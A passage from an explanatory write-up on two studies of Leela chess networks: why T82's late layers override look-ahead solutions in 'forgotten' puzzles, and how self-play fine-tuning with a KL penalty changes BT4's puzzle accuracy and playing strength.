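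Sandmann and colleagues call a puzzle forgotten if an earlier layer ranks the right move first but the final output does not. They collected 8,648 forgotten puzzles and 23,601 solved ones for comparison, and found forgotten puzzles in other Leela networks too. In 98.3% of the forgotten puzzles, the solution starts with a capture, a check or a sacrifice. In 68.3%, T82 plays a quiet move instead.

The final layer drops the solution in only 43.7% of forgotten puzzles, where the right move is still ranked first after the penultimate layer. In the rest, an earlier layer had already dropped it. Some of the early solutions may also be due to chance, since the right move could rank first at any of more than a dozen layers in each puzzle.

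Luck does not explain all of them. The researchers took 2,068 forgotten puzzles in which patching showed look-ahead and the right move still ranked first after the penultimate layer. They cut the one attention weight in head L12H12 that carries information from the third move's destination square to the first move's. The right move then lost first place in 29.9% of the puzzles, compared with 9.8% when they cut the head's other 4,095 weights. Information can also travel by other routes, so 29.9% probably understates how often the solution depended on look-ahead.

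### Recomputing the target

To find out what the training target would have been, the researchers ran Leela's self-play search on every puzzle with the settings that had generated T82's training data, including root noise. Each search stopped when further visits barely changed the distribution. For the forgotten puzzles, the median was 861 visits.

| | Forgotten puzzles | Solved puzzles |
|---|---|---|
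| Mean share of visits on the right move | 93.1% | 95.3% |
| Right move has the most visits | 99.4% | 100.0% |
| Median probability of the right move, penultimate layer | 26.2% | 46.9% |
| Median probability of the right move, final layer | 15.9% | 79.5% |
| Cross-entropy with the target, penultimate layer | 1.72 | 1.03 |
| Cross-entropy with the target, final layer | 2.22 | 0.52 |
| Penultimate layer is nearer the target | 77.5% | 7.3% |

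The target is nearly as clear in the forgotten puzzles as in the solved ones. In 77.5% of the forgotten puzzles, the final layer moves the output away from the target. The researchers chose these puzzles because the final output was wrong, so this figure does not estimate how often the final layer does harm in general. In the solved puzzles, which they chose because the final output was right, the final layer moves the output closer to the target in more than nine cases out of ten.

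In 49 forgotten puzzles, or 0.6%, the search missed the solution. Stockfish confirmed that the solution wins in all of them. In most, the value head rated the position after the winning move as losing, so the search gave that move few visits. The target is wrong in these puzzles, so a network that matched it perfectly would still fail to solve them.

The recomputed targets are not exactly what T82 would have trained on, because T82 guided the new searches, whereas an earlier network guided the searches that produced T82's training data. If the earlier network's value head was less accurate, its searches might have missed more of the solutions. The share of target errors could therefore be higher than 0.6%, though it would have to be far higher to explain most of the forgotten puzzles.

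### What the value head predicts

In 97.0% of forgotten puzzles, the value head rates the position after the right move higher than the position after the move T82 chose. The two heads do not contradict each other, because the policy head chooses a move from the puzzle position, while the value head evaluates the position after each move.

The value head also misjudges the puzzle position itself. On average, it gives the player to move a 21.6% chance of winning and a 36.3% chance of losing. After the right move, its estimate of that player's chance of winning rises to 75.6%. The search can find the solution because it plays the move on its internal board and evaluates the resulting position, which the raw network cannot do in one evaluation.

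Sandmann and colleagues also averaged the value head's predictions for the positions one move later, weighting each by the probability the policy head gives the move leading to it. This gave a 23.0% chance of winning, close to the direct prediction of 21.6%. The two heads are therefore roughly consistent in these positions.

But the value head learned to predict the results of games played with search, and a player with search would usually find the right move here, so the value head's target in these positions would probably be much higher than its prediction. Both heads seem to miss their targets in the same direction, which suggests a shared cause, such as the trunk or the training positions.

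### Steering away from safe moves

The researchers suspected that T82 had learned a general preference for safe moves that overrides its look-ahead. To test this, they took concepts such as king safety and the opponent's threats from Stockfish 8's evaluation function. For each concept, they calculated how much T82's policy tends to raise or lower it, then found the direction in a layer's activations that changes this tendency fastest. They computed these directions on 10,000 positions from ordinary games between chess engines, then added them to or subtracted them from the layer's activations while T82 solved puzzles.

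The best setting reduced the weight T82 gives to limiting the opponent's threats, just before the final layer. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, accuracy rose from 88.6% to 92.4%, measured on puzzles the researchers had not used to choose the strength of the change. With one fixed strength, T82 solved 519 puzzles it had previously missed and missed 129 it had previously solved. The same setting recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles, none of which the researchers had used to select it. Changes along random directions had a much smaller effect.

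This is good evidence that a preference for safe moves contributes to the errors. It is weaker evidence that steering only reveals solutions the network had already found, because the same setting also solved 34.4% of the puzzles in the general set that no layer had solved. Nearly all the forgotten solutions begin with a forcing move, so any change that makes T82 more likely to play risky moves should recover more of them.

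Sandmann and colleagues checked this alternative by measuring how strongly each concept separates captures, checks and sacrifices from other moves. Concepts that separated these moves more strongly also tended to work better for steering. But the concepts for the opponent's threats, the player's own threats and the vulnerability of the opponent's king all worked better than this relationship predicted. The preference therefore seems to involve risk as well as the type of move.

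Every puzzle contains a winning move, usually a tactical one, so a network that favors riskier moves has an advantage that it would not have in ordinary games. The steering result therefore does not show that T82 would play better if its preference for safety were reduced.

### Whether the objective is at fault

A preference for safe moves can lower the training loss even if it causes errors in puzzles. Suppose a certain kind of sacrifice looks tempting in 1,000 training positions but works in only 50 of them. Suppose also that the network's look-ahead is imperfect, and signals a win in 90% of the positions where the sacrifice works and in 10% of those where it fails. The look-ahead then signals a win in 140 positions, and the sacrifice works in only 45 of them.

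If the search gives the sacrifice 90% of the visits when it works and 2% when it fails, the policy head minimises its loss by giving it a probability of about 30% whenever the signal appears. A single safe alternative would get 70% and rank first. In a puzzle collection the sacrifice always works, so this policy head would rank the safe move above the solution every time, even though it makes the best use of its look-ahead on the training positions.

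Sandmann and colleagues suggest that T82 learned a preference that is sensible in its training positions and applies it in puzzles where it conflicts with the solution. They conclude that the error does not come from the training objective, and call it a failure of the network. Their evidence supports the narrower claim that if these positions had been in the training data, the targets for them would nearly always have favoured the right move.

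They acknowledge that the positions most likely never occurred in training. If so, T82 was never penalised directly for its errors in these puzzles, because the objective averages only over positions that did occur. Training may even have favoured the preference that causes these errors if it helped on average. Recomputing the target shows that the search causes little of the error, but it does not show whether the rest comes from the training positions or the network.

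Leela's stored training data could help separate these explanations. Researchers could look for positions where the search clearly favored a sacrifice, and compare T82's final and penultimate layers with the recorded targets. They could also add half of the forgotten puzzles to the ordinary training data, with recomputed targets, and test the network on the other half. If it solved those without getting worse elsewhere, missing positions would be the likely cause. If it improved on puzzles only by making more errors in ordinary positions, the network's limits would matter too, and a larger network might do better.

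The study shows that inferring a network's target from its behaviour can be misleading. For these puzzle positions, the recomputed targets favoured winning over safe play, although T82's moves alone might suggest the opposite. It is also risky to infer from a wrong answer that a network cannot compute the right one.

### A target for a player that can search

Miłosz and colleagues raise a different problem, which is that a raw network can match its target and still play badly. They studied BT4, which learned to imitate a search but plays without one in their experiments, and they describe two mismatches.

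The mistake can be in the choice of target rather than in how well the network imitates it. Visit counts favour moves that are good for a player who will search again on the next turn. In the earlier example, only a player that searches can follow up the sacrifice, so a network that copies the visit counts exactly learns a move that usually loses when it plays without search.

The other mismatch is in the positions. BT4 trained on positions from games played with search. When the raw network chooses the moves, its mistakes can lead to positions that a player using search would rarely reach, so BT4 has had less training on them.

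To address both, the researchers fine-tuned BT4 on games it played against itself without search. They ran 1,024 games at once, advanced each by one turn per training step, and trained for 2,000 steps, or about two million positions.

The update depends on the value head's estimate v(s) of the expected score for the player to move, from 0 for a loss to 1 for a win, with a draw worth one half. If move a leads from position s to position s′, its advantage is

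A(s, a) = (1 − v̄(s′)) − v(s).

The estimate v̄ comes from a slowly updated copy of the network. It is the opponent's expected score, so subtracting it from 1 gives the player's. Suppose the value head gives the player 0.55 before the move and the opponent 0.30 after it. The player's expected score has risen to 1 − 0.30 = 0.70, so the advantage is +0.15 and training makes the move more likely.

The full loss is

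l = −E[ρ · A(s, a) · log p(a)] + β · E[KL(p_base‖p)] + 0.2 · l_v.

The first term is a policy gradient. Its weight ρ, which is at most 1, partly corrects for sampling moves from a version of p that becomes sharper as the value head's prediction of the result becomes more certain. In the second term, p_base is the fixed policy of the original BT4. This term penalises the network for giving little probability to moves that had a high probability under BT4, as cross-entropy does with moves in a search target. The third term trains the value head to match the copy's prediction for the next position, or the actual result if the game has ended.

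### Better at puzzles, about as strong in games

The table compares several versions on 100,000 puzzles and in games without search. The adaptive versions sharpen their move choice in the way just described, while the fixed versions draw moves directly from p. A common alternative to the penalty is an entropy bonus, which rewards the network for spreading probability over all legal moves.

| Training added to BT4 | Puzzle accuracy | Change in Elo rating |
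|---|---|---|
| None | 93.85% | 0 |
| Self-play with the penalty, adaptive | 94.87% | +11.7 ± 8.3 |
| Self-play with the penalty, fixed | 94.72% | +16.6 ± 8.3 |
| Self-play with no penalty, adaptive | 94.06% | +9.8 ± 8.2 |
| Self-play with an entropy bonus, adaptive | 94.90% | −5.8 ± 8.3 |
| Supervised training on puzzle solutions | 96.80% | −258.0 ± 9.1 |

The rating gains are small. A 16.6-point advantage corresponds to an expected score of about 52%. The intervals reflect only chance in the test games, because Miłosz and colleagues trained each version once. They also tested many settings, so the best result probably overstates the true gain. The improvement on puzzles is clearer. The adaptive version with the penalty solved 1,405 new puzzles and failed 383 that were previously solved.

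The version trained on puzzle solutions solved the most puzzles but was about 258 Elo points weaker than the original BT4, which corresponds to scoring roughly one point in five against it. It had the same number of training steps, and none of the test puzzles were in its training data. The researchers attribute the drop in strength to training on a fixed set of positions that differ from those the network reaches in its own games.

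This result also bears on the forgotten puzzles. BT4 quickly learned to solve more puzzles when its training included similar ones, so its earlier errors did not all come from a lack of capacity. The large loss of playing strength fits the idea that some preferences that cause errors in puzzles are useful in games. However, the experiment changed both the positions and the labels, training the network on solution moves instead of visit shares. The training also included no positions where a tempting tactic fails, so it did little to discourage unsound tactics.

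Puzzle accuracy is therefore a poor measure of how well a network has learned to play. A change in training can raise puzzle accuracy by nearly three percentage points while making the network much weaker.

### How far the fine-tuning is model-free

The policy-gradient term counts as model-free pressure because the program plays a move, reaches the next position and uses the value head's estimate there, without simulating any continuation. But most of the information in that estimate was already in BT4's value head, which had learned from the results of games played with search.

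If a game lasts 150 turns on average, only about one position in 150 has the actual result as its value target. The others use the network's prediction for the next position, so a result has to spread backwards through many updates before it affects the evaluation of early positions.

As a result, the fine-tuning may not correct the mismatch in the target straight away. For example, a sacrifice might give the search player an expected score of 0.65 but the raw network only 0.20, because the raw network usually fails to find the moves that follow. If the position before the sacrifice has a value of 0.60, a value head trained on search games gives the sacrifice an advantage of +0.05, while a correct estimate for the raw network's play would give it −0.40. Training would reinforce the sacrifice until the value head had learned from enough of the raw network's losses.

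The value head can also help the policy head directly. Miłosz and colleagues show six puzzles that BT4 solved only after fine-tuning. In five of them, the original value head already rated the position after the winning move above the position after the move BT4 chose. In one of these five, BT4's policy ranked a queen sacrifice third, while its value head gave the sacrifice an expected score of 100% and the alternatives at most 62%. The same pattern appeared in T82's forgotten puzzles. Some of the improvement may therefore come from passing knowledge between the heads rather than learning anything new from reward.

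The penalty is further from model-free training because it trains the network to imitate BT4's original output, which was itself trained to imitate a search. Its gradient on a move's logit is β · (p(a) − p_base(a)). This has the same form as AlphaZero's policy gradient, with BT4's original output, p_base(a), in place of the move's visit share.

Apart from the correction for sampling, the first two terms of the loss together maximise

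q·p − β·KL(p_base‖p),

where q(a) is the estimated score after move a. This is the same kind of problem that AlphaZero's search approximately solves. The difference is that q comes from evaluating one position after the move instead of searching from it, and the prior stays fixed throughout training.

The penalty is weak at β = 0.01, which both penalised runs in the table use. Suppose BT4 gives a safe move 45%, a winning sacrifice 35% and the remaining moves 20%, and the value head scores them at 0.55, 0.75 and 0.50. The policy that best balances value against the penalty gives the sacrifice about 97%. Even if BT4 had given the sacrifice only 1% and the safe move 79%, the sacrifice would still get about 95%.

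Fine-tuning recovered none of the solutions to which BT4 gave less than about 5%, partly because the program rarely plays such moves and so learns little about them in 2,000 steps. The short training, like the penalty, keeps the network close to its search-derived starting point.

The penalty still affects how the policy changes. Without it, the fine-tuned network put 99.9% of its probability on a single sequence for the first four turns of the game, while the network fine-tuned with the penalty spread its probability over many openings.

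Freezing the value head during fine-tuning would help show where the gains come from. If the gains stayed about the same, they would come mainly from knowledge BT4 had gained from search games. If they disappeared, the results of the new games would matter more than the small number of finished games suggests.

Miłosz and colleagues conjecture that fine-tuning also reverses the late-layer override found in T82. In 71% of the positions where BT4 chose the wrong move, it ranked the right one second, which could happen if a late layer had demoted it. But they did not read BT4's earlier layers before and after fine-tuning, so they have not tested whether the same mechanism is involved.

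The study also changed the training signal and the training positions together, so it does not show which mismatch matters more. To test the effect of the positions alone, researchers could train on positions from the raw network's own games, labelled with search visit counts. They could test the signal alone by applying the advantage update to positions from stored search games. If the first experiment gave most of the gain, BT4's weakness would come mainly from unfamiliar positions, and imitating a search would still be a suitable way to train a network that plays without one.
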